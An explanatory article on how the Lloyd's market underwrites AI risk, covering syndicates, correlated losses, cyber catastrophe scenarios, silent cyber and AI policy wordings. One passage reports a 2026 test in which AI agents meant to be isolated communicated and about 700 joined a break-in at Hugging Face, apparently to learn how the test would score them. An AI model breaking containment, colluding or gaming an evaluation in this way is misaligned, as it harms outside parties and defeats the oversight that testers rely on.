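# Lloyd's of London and the insurance of AI risk

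## How the Lloyd's market takes on a new risk

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace in the City of London where separate groups of investors insure commercial risks, often with several groups sharing one risk. It grew out of Edward Lloyd's seventeenth-century coffee house. According to HMRC's *Introduction to Lloyd's*, a manual from the UK tax authority, shipowners and merchants there signed the foot of a slip of paper, each accepting part of the risk to a ship or cargo, so that no one person would bear a catastrophic loss. The word underwriter comes from this practice and means someone who decides whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what terms.

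Insurance works most easily when insurers have a long record of frequent losses. Car insurers can use decades of accident records to set a premium, the price a customer pays for cover. They have no such record for artificial intelligence. A business may owe damages if its chatbot gives a customer false advice, or if a model it uses to screen loan applications grows less accurate as the economy changes. Lloyd's underwriters faced a similar lack of records with aircraft, satellites and cyber attacks, and some of the first firms to sell insurance against AI errors have gone to them for backing. In Lloyd's *2026 Strategy* (2026), the chief executive, Patrick Tiernan, says he wants the market to be "bold in embracing nascent risks" while keeping its discipline. How far it can do both depends on how the market works.

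### Who does what

The members of Lloyd's, rather than Lloyd's itself, provide the insurance. They are insurance groups, listed companies, limited partnerships and some individuals, who put up capital and join syndicates to accept risks. According to Lloyd's *Understanding our marketplace*, a syndicate forms for a single calendar year and is not a legal entity. In practice, most syndicates form again each year with similar members, who have the right but no duty to continue. Investors can therefore back a new class of business for one year and decline to back the next year's policies, though they remain liable for those they have already backed.

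A company called a managing agent runs each syndicate. It employs the underwriters, buys reinsurance (insurance for insurers) and handles claims. Two state regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, supervise managing agents, as does the Corporation of Lloyd's, which runs the market. The Corporation reviews each syndicate's capital and provides shared services, but it does not underwrite policies.

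Most customers come through brokers, who act for the buyer. A managing agent may also authorise an outside firm, called a coverholder, to issue policies on a syndicate's behalf under a contract called a binder. Lloyd's' *How the market works* lists 77 syndicates, 52 managing agents, 384 brokers and 3,464 coverholders at the end of 2022.

The Lloyd's market wrote £34.7 billion of gross premium in the first half of 2026, at a combined ratio of 90.8%, according to Lloyd's (2026). The combined ratio is claims plus expenses, divided by premium earned, so 90.8 pence of each pound earned went to claims and expenses. The other 9.2 pence was underwriting profit, before any investment income. Above 100%, underwriting loses money. A good half-year is weak evidence about rare disasters, since a catastrophe doesn't affect the ratio until it happens. The Corporation's own target is a ten-year average below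 95%.

On 4 November 2026 the Corporation announced changes to this operating model, with the stated aim of making the market simpler and cheaper to do business in without lowering standards of oversight. *Lloyd's of London Forms New Oversight Arm in Efficiency Push* (Kehnscherper, 2026) reported that one function under Rachel Turk will take over governance, performance, reserving (the money syndicates set aside for unpaid claims) and setting each syndicate's capital. The teams that monitor accumulated risks and calculate how much capital Lloyd's needs will report to the chief financial officer, Jim Bichard. A "global functional model" should make the Corporation's offices around the world work more alike, and Tiernan said a "low-teen" number of jobs might go.

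Syndicates still underwrite and members still pay the losses, but these changes affect who inside the Corporation would be placed to notice trouble with AI. Turk's staff would ask whether a particular syndicate holds enough capital for the AI policies it writes, while Bichard's would look for a single failure that could affect many syndicates at once. The two questions have different answers, for reasons that a single policy illustrates.

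### One policy, three syndicates

Suppose a hospital group wants $25 million of cover against claims from patients whom its scan-reading software misdiagnoses. Its broker takes the details to an underwriter at a syndicate with experience of medical or technology risks. They negotiate the premium, the wording and the excess, which is the part of any loss the hospitals bear themselves. If the underwriter accepts the terms, the syndicate takes a percentage of the risk and becomes the lead.

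The broker then shows the lead's terms to other underwriters, inside or outside Lloyd's, who decide how much of the risk to take on those terms. Followers rely partly on the lead's judgment because they don't have the time or data to price every risk themselves. This saves money on established risks, but it makes the lead a bottleneck for new ones, because followers have no terms to consider until an underwriter is willing to name a price.

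Say the lead offers to take 60%, a second syndicate 40% and a third 25%. That comes to 125%, so the broker scales every share down in proportion.

| Syndicate | Share offered | Final share | Most it can owe | Its part of a $10 million claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 60% | 48% | $12 million | $4.8 million |
| Second | 40% | 32% | $8 million | $3.2 million |
| Third | 25% | 20% | $5 million | $2.0 million |

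The syndicates split the premium in the same proportions. If the hospitals agree, each underwriter signs the slip, the modern version of the coffee-house paper. When a claim comes in, the lead normally examines it for the others, and each syndicate pays its own share.

HMRC's *Insurance underwritten at Lloyd's of London* describes members as underwriting "on a several basis", which means that each is liable only for its own share. If the third syndicate cannot pay its $5 million, the hospitals cannot claim the difference from the lead.

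Lloyd's' *Capital structure* sets out the order in which funds are available to pay claims. Syndicate funds come first. The managing agent holds all premiums in trust, and no member may take a profit until the syndicate has provided for its liabilities. Next come members' funds, the capital that each member has deposited at Lloyd's. Central assets, which include the Central Fund, come last. If the third syndicate's trust funds yielded $3 million and its members' deposits another $1.5 million, and the members had nothing more to give, the Council of Lloyd's, the market's governing body, would decide whether to pay the final $500,000 from central assets.

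At the end of 2025, the syndicates held £95.3 billion in the first of these layers, and members' deposits came to £31.1 billion. The Central Fund held £3.2 billion, backed by about £3.0 billion that the Corporation could call in and some £660 million of its own assets and subordinated debt. In its strategy, Lloyd's describes the whole chain as "more than $160 billion deep". No single claim could draw on all of that money, because most of it is held separately and one member's deposit can't be used to pay another's debts. Only the last, much smaller layer is shared by all members.

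Each member's deposit depends on a forecast of its syndicate's losses. The managing agent estimates the capital the syndicate would need to meet its losses with 99.5% confidence, and must count losses until every claim is settled rather than stop after twelve months. The Corporation reviews the estimate and adds 35% to set the requirement. Estimates for storms or shipwrecks draw on a long history of losses, while those for misdiagnosis by software rely much more on judgment. The 35% addition is the same however good that judgment is.

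### What makes a risk insurable

To judge which risks private insurers can carry, economists and actuaries usually start with eight criteria that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses them to six.

1. The loss must be random. An insurer can cover a scanner that might fail, but not one that everybody knows to be broken.
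2. Someone must be able to assess how probable a loss is and how severe it would be.
3. Losses must be independent, so that one policyholder's misfortune does not come with everyone else's.
4. The largest possible loss must have a bound.
5. The premium must be one that the customer can afford and the insurer can accept.
6. The loss must not come from an intentional act, nor from moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss.

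Few commercial risks fully pass all six, but underwriters can make up for most shortcomings. A limit, the most that a policy will pay, caps the loss. An excess gives the customer some reason to be careful. Where data are poor, an underwriter can charge more, take 5% of the risk instead of 50%, and look again in a year. It is much harder to make up for losses that are not independent of one another.

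Consider an insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. On average ten policies will suffer a loss, so the expected total is $10 million. That remains true whatever connects the policies to one another. The spread around the average is another matter. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far the total strays from its average, is

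$1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $3.1 million.

In most years, claims will total between $4 million and $16 million. To be able to pay all claims in 99.5% of years, an insurer would need about $19 million, which it could raise from premiums and a modest amount of capital.

If a single cause instead triggers either every loss or none, the expected total is still $10 million. In 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing and its combined ratio looks excellent, but in the remaining year it owes $1 billion. The standard deviation is $99.5 million, and the insurer needs the full $1 billion to cover its losses in 99.5% of years.

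The common cause need not be that strong to do harm. If ρ (rho) stands for the correlation between any two policies, from 0 for independent losses to 1 for losses that always come together, the standard deviation is

$1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 999ρ)).

A correlation of only 0.01, which would be hard to detect in a short claims history, raises the standard deviation from $3.1 million to about $10.4 million. At that correlation, the standard deviation stays roughly as large as the expected loss however many policies the insurer sells, whereas with independent losses, selling a hundred times as many policies would cut it to a tenth of its previous size relative to the expected loss.

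If the common cause had a one-in-300 chance instead of one in 100, a capital test at 99.5% confidence would show no loss for this insurer, because the test excludes the worst 0.5% of outcomes. A real syndicate's portfolio is more varied than this one, and its managers can examine rarer scenarios separately, but only if somebody has thought of them.

The issue arises with AI because many businesses build their products on the same few general-purpose models. A fault in one supplier's model could affect a hospital, a bank and a law firm in the same week, even though they seem to be unrelated customers. Leung and colleagues regard this concentration as the only new problem among the hard cases at the edge of insurability. The all-or-nothing example overstates the correlation, since businesses use models for different tasks, with different safeguards, and many would escape a given fault. Claims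 data cannot yet show where the true correlation lies between the two extremes. Futureset, a research programme at Lloyd's, instead uses scenarios to study shocks of this kind.

Splitting policies among syndicates does not reduce the total loss. If ten syndicates each held a tenth of all 1,000 policies, the common failure would cost each of them $100 million on the same day, and the market would still owe $1 billion. Lloyd's lists its capacity to share out risks, and so avoid concentration, among the market's strengths. Sharing does this for one very large policy, such as the hospitals' $25 million, but not for a thousand small policies with a hidden cause of loss in common. Every syndicate sharing those policies would lose money at once, and many might run short of capital together and turn to the one Central Fund.

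### The Lloyd's Lab

A new product usually runs into trouble earlier, at the second criterion, because few people understand both the technology and how to write a policy. Lloyd's set up an accelerator, the Lloyd's Lab, in 2018 to bring technologists and underwriters together. The Lab takes start-ups in cohorts. Shortlisted applicants pitch to people from the market, and those who win a place spend about ten weeks developing a product with mentors from syndicates and other market firms. A mentor can tell a founder which existing policies already cover part of the risk, what evidence an underwriter would want before quoting, and which wording a claims department would reject. The mentor's employer may also become the product's first backer.

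Joining the Lab does not entitle a start-up to sell insurance. To issue policies itself, it must persuade a managing agent to lend it capacity, which is a share of the amount a syndicate can underwrite, and it must be approved as a coverholder. The binder then sets which risks it may accept, up to what limit, in which countries and at what prices, and who handles claims. These restrictions matter because a coverholder typically earns commission on the policies it sells, while the syndicate's members bear the losses. The AI insurer Armilla took this route. It joined the Lab's tenth cohort in 2023, designed a warranty and a liability policy for AI products there, and secured further capacity from syndicates, according to *Armilla AI*, published by Lloyd's. Testudo, another Lab graduate, also insures losses from AI.

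Firms like these insure AI, which is a different business from using AI to insure other things, though the trade press tends to group both as innovation. Ki is the best-known Lloyd's example of an insurer that uses AI. Brit, an established Lloyd's insurer, launched it as a syndicate in 2020 with help from Google Cloud. Ki's algorithm decides how large a share to take of risks that chosen lead underwriters have already priced. Ki did not come through the Lab, and it has since separated from Brit. If its algorithm misjudges a cargo ship, Ki's backers lose money on an ordinary marine policy, whereas Armilla's customers are insured against errors by their own models.

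## What Lloyd's research says about AI and cyber catastrophe

Four years before Armilla joined the Lloyd's Lab, Lloyd's suggested the kind of product Armilla would design there. In *Taking control* (2019), Lloyd's and the University of Surrey pointed out that companies selling algorithms to other businesses, for instance to detect fraud in online sales, might want insurance in case wrong decisions by the algorithms harmed their clients. Underwriters can take on that risk one customer at a time. Two later Lloyd's publications, a 2023 scenario of an attack on payments systems and a 2024 report on what criminals might do with generative AI, deal with losses that hit many policyholders at once. The 2024 report included forecasts for the following two years, which are now over.

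### The 2019 report

Surrey's academics and Lloyd's staff drew on workshops and interviews with managing agents, insurers and start-ups from the Lab's first cohort. They were writing more than three years before ChatGPT's release, and their examples included driverless cars, medical diagnosis and simple chatbots.

They sorted the risks into four areas. The first, transparency and trust, covered the difficulty of finding out why a deep neural network, a program that learns patterns from data, has reached a conclusion. The second, ethics, covered the danger that a system trained on historical records would repeat the prejudices in them. The third, liability, was legally uncertain. A manufacturer normally answers for defects in its product, but a learning system may do harm through the way it interprets a situation, and courts might divide the blame among the manufacturer, the AI's designer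 and the business using it. The fourth was security, where AI could spot attacks faster but also help criminals carry them out.

Lloyd's and Surrey expected AI to affect seven types of insurance: product liability and recall, motor liability, medical malpractice, cyber, political risk, fidelity (which covers employers against dishonest staff) and professional indemnity (which covers professionals accused of bad advice or careless work). Some claims could arise indirectly. Diagnostic software might raise a false alarm that leads a patient to undergo an unnecessary invasive procedure. A criminal might take over a company's chatbot and use it to launch an attack, leaving the company liable unless it could show it had taken reasonable security measures.

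A survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents managing agents, offers a partial check on that list. It asked underwriters about possible AI losses in professional indemnity, cyber, product recall, and accident and health. According to CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios*, 144 people replied, 94% of them underwriters. They gave professional indemnity the highest potential impact, as the association reported in *LMA survey maps underwriters’ views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026). The summary of the 2019 report had also named professional indemnity, but it was the only one of the seven types for which the summary didn't explain how AI would cause claims. The survey therefore supports including professional indemnity in the list, but suggests that it deserved more attention. However, the survey recorded opinions about imagined losses, and it left out motor,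 fidelity and political risk.

### An attack on the payments system

The 2019 summary also warned that security breaches in interconnected AI systems could deeply damage the whole economy, but it did not estimate the cost. In October 2023 Futureset and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated the cost of a systemic cyber attack, using a scenario that did not depend on AI. The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* describes the scenario. Attackers hide malicious code in routine updates to software that financial firms use to verify payments, and the updates reach tens of thousands of networks. Customers cannot pay for goods, banks cannot clear payments, and lending between banks stops. Meanwhile, the attackers divert money to their own accounts.

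Lloyd's (2023) estimated a global loss of $3.5 trillion over five years, measured in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. The United States would lose $1.1 trillion (roughly 31% of the total), China $470 billion (13%) and Japan $200 billion (6%). Lloyd's expected most of the shock in the first year and a full recovery by the third.

The $3.5 trillion is an average over three versions of the attack.

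| Severity | Global loss over five years | Stated probability | Stated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | 1 in 30 years |
| Severe | about $9 trillion (derived below) | 0.50% | 1 in 200 years |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | 1 in 1,000 years |

The three probabilities add up to 3.94%, and 3.94% of $3.5 trillion is $138 billion. That agrees with the expected loss of $140 billion that Lloyd's published, so the average must weight each loss by its probability. If L is the loss in the middle case, in trillions of dollars, then

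(3.32 × 2.2 + 0.50 × L + 0.12 × 16) ÷ 3.94 = 3.5,

and L comes to about 9. The answer is approximate because the published figures are rounded. In *Counting the economic cost*, the web page that accompanies the scenario, Lloyd's gives $2.3 trillion for the mildest case, which would bring the middle one down to about $8.5 trillion.

The 3.3% that news coverage reported for the whole scenario is therefore the probability of its mildest version alone. The period it covers is also unclear. In the same line, Lloyd's gives 3.32% as the chance of the attack in the next five years and calls the attack a one-in-30-year event. These can't both be right, because an attack that happens once in 30 years on average has a 3.3% chance of happening in any single year and nearly a 16% chance over five. If 3.32% is the five-year figure, such an attack would happen about once in 150 years.

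Insurers worldwide collected just over $9 billion in cyber premiums in 2022. If the probabilities cover five years, the expected loss is $28 billion a year, about three times those premiums. If they are annual, it is $140 billion a year, more than fifteen times the premiums. Lloyd's forecast that premiums would reach between $13 billion and $25 billion by 2025, which is still less than the lower estimate of the expected loss.

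Neither ratio shows that insurers charge too little, because much of the lost output would never become a claim. Suppose card payments fail for a week. A café without a cyber policy loses $10,000 of sales, which lowers GDP but costs insurers nothing. A retailer loses $20 million, but its policy caps the payout at $5 million. A furniture maker loses a week's orders and makes them up the following month, so annual GDP hardly changes. Its insurer may still have to pay for engineers to restore its data. To estimate claims from lost output, an underwriter would need to know who holds policies, on what terms, and how long each business could trade without the payments system.

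A GDP model can show which economies would suffer together and how far the damage might exceed what insurers could pay, but it can't be used to set a premium or a syndicate's capital. Lloyd's notes that the scenario neither replaces nor informs the disaster exercises that syndicates must carry out.

The probabilities are also open to doubt, and the evidence does not support stating them to two decimal places. Lloyd's acknowledges that there are few precedents, and that most payment firms run their own, largely different software, so an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated to spread among them. The scenario needs several unprecedented attacks to succeed at once. The Record contrasted it with the British government's National Risk Register, whose worst case was an attack on a single financial network, with only a "remote chance" of happening.

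### What criminals might do with generative AI

Lloyd's published *Generative AI* on 12 March 2024, although parts of the text describe the situation in September 2023 and the paper is sometimes dated to that year. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could already search code for weaknesses and write convincing phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. Yet they had made little visible difference to cybercrime. Lloyd's attributed this to the cost of computing and to precautions taken by the companies that built the models. These companies ran the models on private servers, monitored their use and trained them to refuse harmful requests.

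According to Lloyd's research, these barriers were weakening. In early 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's Llama model, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. Meta released a stronger version openly that July. Developers soon produced variants without the safety training, and by September a good laptop could run a model comparable to GPT-3.5, with no internet connection and no one monitoring its use.

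Lloyd's then rated four drivers of cyber risk on how strong the evidence was that AI was affecting each one and how much difference AI might make.

| Driver | What AI might change | Evidence | Potential impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability discovery | Attackers find flaws in software cheaply and in bulk | High | Very high |
| Campaign planning and execution | Attackers automate research on targets, phishing and impersonation | High | High |
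| Risk and reward | Attackers hide their identity and their money better | Low | Low to medium |
| Single points of failure | Many businesses depend on a few AI providers | Low in the summary table, medium in the text | Medium to high in the summary table, very high in the text |

Vulnerability discovery received the top rating because an attack usually needs several flaws in sequence: one to get into a network, others to move through it, and another to do damage. Knowing more flaws makes every step easier. Defenders can search with the same tools, but Lloyd's expected attackers to gain more from them. A criminal group can spend months on one obscure product, while a company's security team has to justify its budget, and some old industrial software is difficult or impossible to fix.

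The inconsistent rating of single points of failure would leave an underwriter who read only the summary table less worried about them than one who read further. This matters more than it would for any other driver. Cheaper phishing produces more claims of a familiar kind, but a failure at an AI provider on which thousands of policyholders rely produces accumulation, in which many policies suffer losses at once from one cause. Even a weak link between policies' losses greatly increases the capital an insurer needs. Lloyd's described several ways accumulation could happen. Somebody might poison a dataset that many developers use for training, or coding assistants might write the same flaw into thousands of programs. Insurers might add to the problem themselves if they let similar models choose their risks and so made the same mistakes.

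Lloyd's divided AI safety into three areas and covered only one, malicious use by people. It treated harmful content, which includes bias and breaches of privacy, as outside its scope. It left out dangerous autonomy and advanced capabilities because it had no numbers or good qualitative information about them.

### How the forecasts have fared

Lloyd's expected small cyber losses to become more frequent, severe and varied for 12 to 24 months and then level off as defences caught up. If that period began at publication, the growth should have ended by March 2026 at the latest.

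The discovery of flaws has sped up. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI, so the driver that Lloyd's rated highest has behaved much as Lloyd's predicted. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but because the total has grown, that means about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, against fewer than 700 the year before.

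An exploited flaw costs an insurer money only if a policyholder runs the affected software, attackers get in before the policyholder installs the fix, the damage exceeds the excess, and the policy covers it. One flaw in a popular product can therefore lead to more claims than a thousand flaws in obscure products. Some of the increase may be good news, since criminals can no longer secretly use a flaw that a researcher has reported and the maker has repaired.

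The number and size of claims would settle whether insured losses have followed. Other evidence is mixed. CyberCube's *PRA DyGIST 2026 Response Center* (2026), a page from a firm that models cyber losses, quotes background notes that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) wrote for a stress test in May 2026. The PRA described cyber attacks as still growing more frequent, partly because attackers were using AI to choose targets and deceive staff. But it was extrapolating from real conditions to worse ones that might reasonably follow, so the notes are weak evidence of what had already happened.

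Prices have moved the other way. Wells (2026) reported in *Lloyd’s warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors* that Lloyd's told its market in May that cyber rates were only marginally adequate and weakening rapidly. Insurers do not usually cut prices during a surge in claims, though strong competition can push them to do so. Lloyd's plainly did not take falling rates as proof that the risk had shrunk. On this evidence, Lloyd's was probably right that attacks would increase and wrong about when they would level off. Neither part of the forecast has been settled for insured losses.

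Lloyd's based its forecast for cyber catastrophes on the motives of attackers. Criminals mostly want to stay hidden and hit chosen targets, so a criminal attack tends to become a catastrophe only when they lose control of it. AI might help them reach more businesses, but it would also help them target their attacks more precisely. Lloyd's therefore expected a moderate rise in such catastrophes, which it treated separately from destructive attacks by states. It wrote that a sharp rise was "very unlikely" without massive improvements in AI, which it considered improbable because of industry oversight.

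That reasoning was weak when Lloyd's published it, because the same report described the safeguards around AI as breaking down. The massive improvements have since arrived. This removes the main reason to think that catastrophes would not become much more likely, though it does not prove that they have. Past losses cannot settle the question either. Rachel Turk of Lloyd's told the market in May that it had no historical data on catastrophic cyber losses, which left assumptions about them "widely open to interpretation".

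An incident in July 2026 exposed a different weakness in the argument. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how the test would score them. They were not criminals weighing rewards against the risk of arrest, and no person had chosen Hugging Face as a target. The break-in belongs to the category that Lloyd's had set aside for lack of information. Underwriters now have to consider that category, although one incident cannot show how often such attacks will happen or what they would cost insurers.

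The Bank of England has since been much more concerned than Lloyd's was in 2024. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, it judged that cyber and operational risks had "risen significantly". It cited more capable agents and openly available models, recent incidents in which developers had struggled to control agents, and financial firms' reliance on common technologies and providers. The Bank was assessing threats to the financial system, not counting disasters, but its judgment fits the "very high" rating in the text of the 2024 report better than the milder one in the summary table.

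### From scenarios to insured losses

Lloyd's has another set of scenarios, less well known outside the market, that does produce estimates of insured losses. The compulsory events in its *Realistic Disaster Scenarios* include cyber, a Florida windstorm and a Japanese earthquake. Every syndicate must estimate what each event would cost it, and the Corporation adds up the estimates. This exercise is the most likely to reveal common causes that no single syndicate can see, provided the scenario resembles the event that eventually happens. Lloyd's is now revising its cyber scenarios, and its instructions for 2026 provide for syndicates to report on the old and new ones at the same dates so that it can compare the losses.

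The PRA put similar questions to the wider industry in May 2026, when its stress test took 25 large insurers, including the Lloyd's market, through three weeks of simulated disasters. One was a cyber attack that resembled the 2023 payments scenario but hit factories instead of banks. In the scenario, attackers used AI to deceive staff at a software company, then sent its manufacturing customers an update containing ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. The disruption then spread to energy, telecommunications, retail, transport and other industries that depended on the manufacturers. Some uninfected factories shut down as a precaution, and insurers had to decide whether their policies covered these shutdowns.

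The results came out on 23 November. No insurer fell below its required capital, according to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026). The cyber attack caused fairly modest losses before reinsurance, but insurers' losses after reinsurance were within the range of those from the natural catastrophes. Reinsurance must therefore have absorbed a smaller share of the cyber losses than of the losses from at least some of the natural catastrophes. It absorbed about 72% of losses across all the insured events.

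The modest total is less informative than it looks. Insurers' estimates varied considerably and relied heavily on judgment, and several insurers had trouble finding out which technology and suppliers their customers depended on. Without that information, an insurer cannot tell which of its policies a single failure would affect, whether the failure starts in factory software or in an AI model.

Lloyd's welcomed the results as a sign of the market's resilience, but the PRA had designed the exercise mainly to examine how insurers manage a crisis and did not treat it as a pass-or-fail test. According to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Risk, Sustainability and Climate Risk Update, Q3 2026* (2026), Lloyd's also found that the strength of its central assets after a major disaster depends on how quickly members put up fresh capital, which the Corporation can't reliably predict for each member.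 In the exercise, syndicates could rebuild largely from the surpluses of several profitable years, but risk officers in the market noted that syndicates might not have such surpluses if the same disaster happened at another time. The PRA has no plans to run another stress test of general insurers before 2029.

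## How AI losses are written into and out of policies

Questions like the one about factory shutdowns in the PRA's exercise arise whenever losses have a new cause that the policy's drafters did not consider. Lloyd's spent several years settling such questions for cyber attacks, and underwriters now face them for AI.

### Silent cyber

In June 2017 attackers hid malicious code, later named NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread around the world within hours and wiped computers at companies that were not involved in any dispute with Ukraine. The drugmaker Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion and claimed on its "all risks" property policies, which covered any physical loss or damage they did not exclude. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war, but in 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the exclusion did not apply.

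NotPetya drew attention to silent cyber, meaning cyber losses that may fall under a policy whose wording neither includes nor excludes them. An insurer with such policies has charged nothing for the risk and has probably left it out when estimating what one attack might cost. The customer may have to go to court to find out whether it is covered.

Lloyd's dealt with the problem in a bulletin to the market on 4 July 2019. *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019) required every policy either to exclude cyber losses or to cover them expressly. If a policy did neither, Lloyd's regarded it as "non-affirmative" and the underwriter had to change it. Cyber risk included accidents and omissions as well as malicious acts, and damage to data as well as to physical property.

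The rule applied first to property damage policies starting on or after 1 January 2020, in 19 classes of business that ranged from offshore energy to fine art and livestock. Liability insurance and treaty reinsurance, which covers a whole portfolio of an insurer's policies, were to follow in two phases during 2020 and 2021. Coverholders could keep issuing silent policies until their binders came up for renewal. Where local law forbade changing the wording, managing agents had to treat the policy as covering cyber risk when they added up their exposure.

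The 2019 rule required policies to be clear but let underwriters choose whether to cover or exclude cyber losses. On 16 August 2022, Lloyd's went further to limit the accumulation of losses. Its bulletin, described in Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber attack insurance exclusions*, required cyber policies themselves to exclude some state-backed attacks, including those that seriously impair a state's ability to function. In a later bulletin, *State backed cyber attack wordings*, Lloyd's accepted that some state-backed attacks do not threaten the wider market, while some other events do. It singled out states because they may attack one another specifically to make whole systems fail.

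### Why AI is harder to pin down

Silent AI is the same uncertainty about losses in which an AI system played a part. Leung and colleagues consider it the harder problem because AI can play a part in a loss in four ways.

AI may cause a loss, as when diagnostic software misses a tumour. It may also be a criminal's tool. Fraudsters used a deepfake of a finance chief to take $25 million from the engineering firm Arup, and an insurer could reasonably call that an ordinary theft in which AI made the deception more convincing. AI may be the product that failed, as when a company sells fraud-detection software that stops working. Or it may be incidental, as when an architect uses AI to summarise a meeting about a building whose roof later leaks for unrelated reasons.

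A clause that excludes "cyber attack" would not apply to most of these cases, while one that excludes any loss involving AI might also exclude a claim over the architect's roof. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) reports that early court rulings have gone against the businesses that use AI rather than its developers. If that continues, the losses will fall on ordinary companies' liability policies, where insurers are least likely to look for them.

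The Lloyd's Market Association's *Understanding artificial intelligence risk in insurance products* (2025) makes a reasonable case that AI risk is a subset of cyber risk because AI is software. If a water company's software puts too much of a chemical into the supply and customers fall ill, a negligent company is liable whether or not the software uses AI. The association's model cyber clauses define "computer system" to include software, and cyber clauses remain mandatory for nearly all classes of insurance at Lloyd's. On this argument, most policies already address AI through their cyber clauses.

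That suits the waterworks but works less well for a business that sells advice, because a cyber exclusion can then remove cover the business would have had if a person had made the same mistake.

### One false answer, several policies

Suppose a chatbot on an accountancy firm's website tells a client that he can sell a warehouse free of tax. He sells it, receives a tax bill for £300,000 and sues the firm. The firm probably can't avoid liability by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline to a discount that its chatbot had invented. Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* cites the case as a sign that courts will treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own.

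The firm would first turn to its professional indemnity policy. If an accountant had used AI to draft the advice and sent it on without checking it, this would look like a familiar claim. The Lloyd's Market Association compares it to relying on the work of junior staff. But the chatbot answered the client directly. According to Law360's *AI chatbot liability gaps in UK professional indemnity and cyber insurance* (2025), professional indemnity policies typically don't cover that case, and lawyers blame the standard exclusions that insurers introduced to limit cyber losses. Cover for the same wrong advice may therefore depend on whether a person passed it on.

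Whether a policy covers an AI loss depends largely on which clause it contains. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Potential for AI (cyber) exposure in LMA model cyber clauses* (2026) rates the clauses by how much AI risk they leave with the insurer. Full exclusions rate low, exclusions that restore some cover rate medium, and full grants of cover rate high. It lists clauses at all three levels for professional liability, so of two accountancy firms with otherwise similar policies, one could be covered for an AI loss and the other not.

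Ropes & Gray point out that cyber policies usually cover security incidents or breaches of personal data, and a chatbot misstating tax law is neither. A cyber policy might cover the error if a hacker had tampered with the data behind the chatbot.

General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, but the client has only lost money. If a hardware shop's chatbot told a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes put her in hospital, a general liability policy could apply. If the firm had bought its chatbot from a supplier, it might try to recover the £300,000 from the supplier, whose technology errors and omissions policy covers mistakes in technology products and services. Ropes & Gray doubt that this cover is dependable either, because insurers did not draft it for software whose answers vary, and they are increasingly adding exclusions.

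Insurers know little about how often AI might cause losses. In the Lloyd's Market Association's survey of underwriters, 58% of those who considered wrong advice from AI thought a claim might reach the policy's full limit. No scenario drew more than 19 responses, so the 58% represents at most about 11 people. Many respondents found the questions hard to answer because they collect little information about how their customers use AI.

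### No mandate for AI

Lloyd's does not appear to have issued an equivalent of the 2019 rule for AI by early December 2026. It last stated a public position in May, when Rachel Turk told the market that AI was raising new questions about coverage. Wells reported that she urged underwriters to regulate themselves and conceded that Lloyd's had a mixed history of dictating wording. Her immediate concern was whether cyber policies were meant to cover liability claims. She told Insurance Times that Lloyd's was working on this with the Lloyd's Market Association but was "not seeking to become prescriptive".

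Competition makes self-regulation harder, because an insurer that adds an AI exclusion may lose the customer to a rival whose policy doesn't mention AI. Insurance Insider found that falling prices for liability cover were making insurers reluctant to exclude AI losses. The 2019 bulletin removed this problem within Lloyd's because it bound every syndicate.

A mandate would need a workable definition of AI, though. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to Lloyd's underwriters by a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, gives a sample definition that covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Read literally, that includes a spam filter. Underwriters who had to either cover or exclude AI under this definition would be deciding whether to insure most of what a modern office does. Under a narrower definition,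 policies would still not state whether they cover many of the awkward cases.

### The Armilla policy

Some underwriters have instead written affirmative cover, meaning policies that explicitly insure AI failures. The best-known Lloyd's example comes from Armilla.

Armilla began with a warranty, which Weldon (2025), in *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?*, describes as a reinsurer-backed performance guarantee that an AI vendor gives its customers. The warranty pays if the system operates outside agreed limits and causes a financial loss. Under an ordinary errors and omissions policy, the customer would have to sue the vendor to be compensated.

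The insurer Chaucer worked with Armilla on an earlier product of this type and found that customers wanted wider protection against liability. It had known Armilla since the Lloyd's Lab and sponsored its application to become a coverholder. On 22 April 2025 Chaucer (2025) announced the new liability policy, under a binder that Chaucer leads. American businesses can buy it, and it applies to claims worldwide. It covers the cost of defending and settling claims by third parties that arise from:

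- false or misleading outputs, often called hallucinations
- model drift, a decline in performance over time
- other mechanical failures or departures from the AI's expected behaviour.

Because the policy covers only third-party losses, it would pay the accountancy firm's client but would not compensate the firm for customers who left in disgust.

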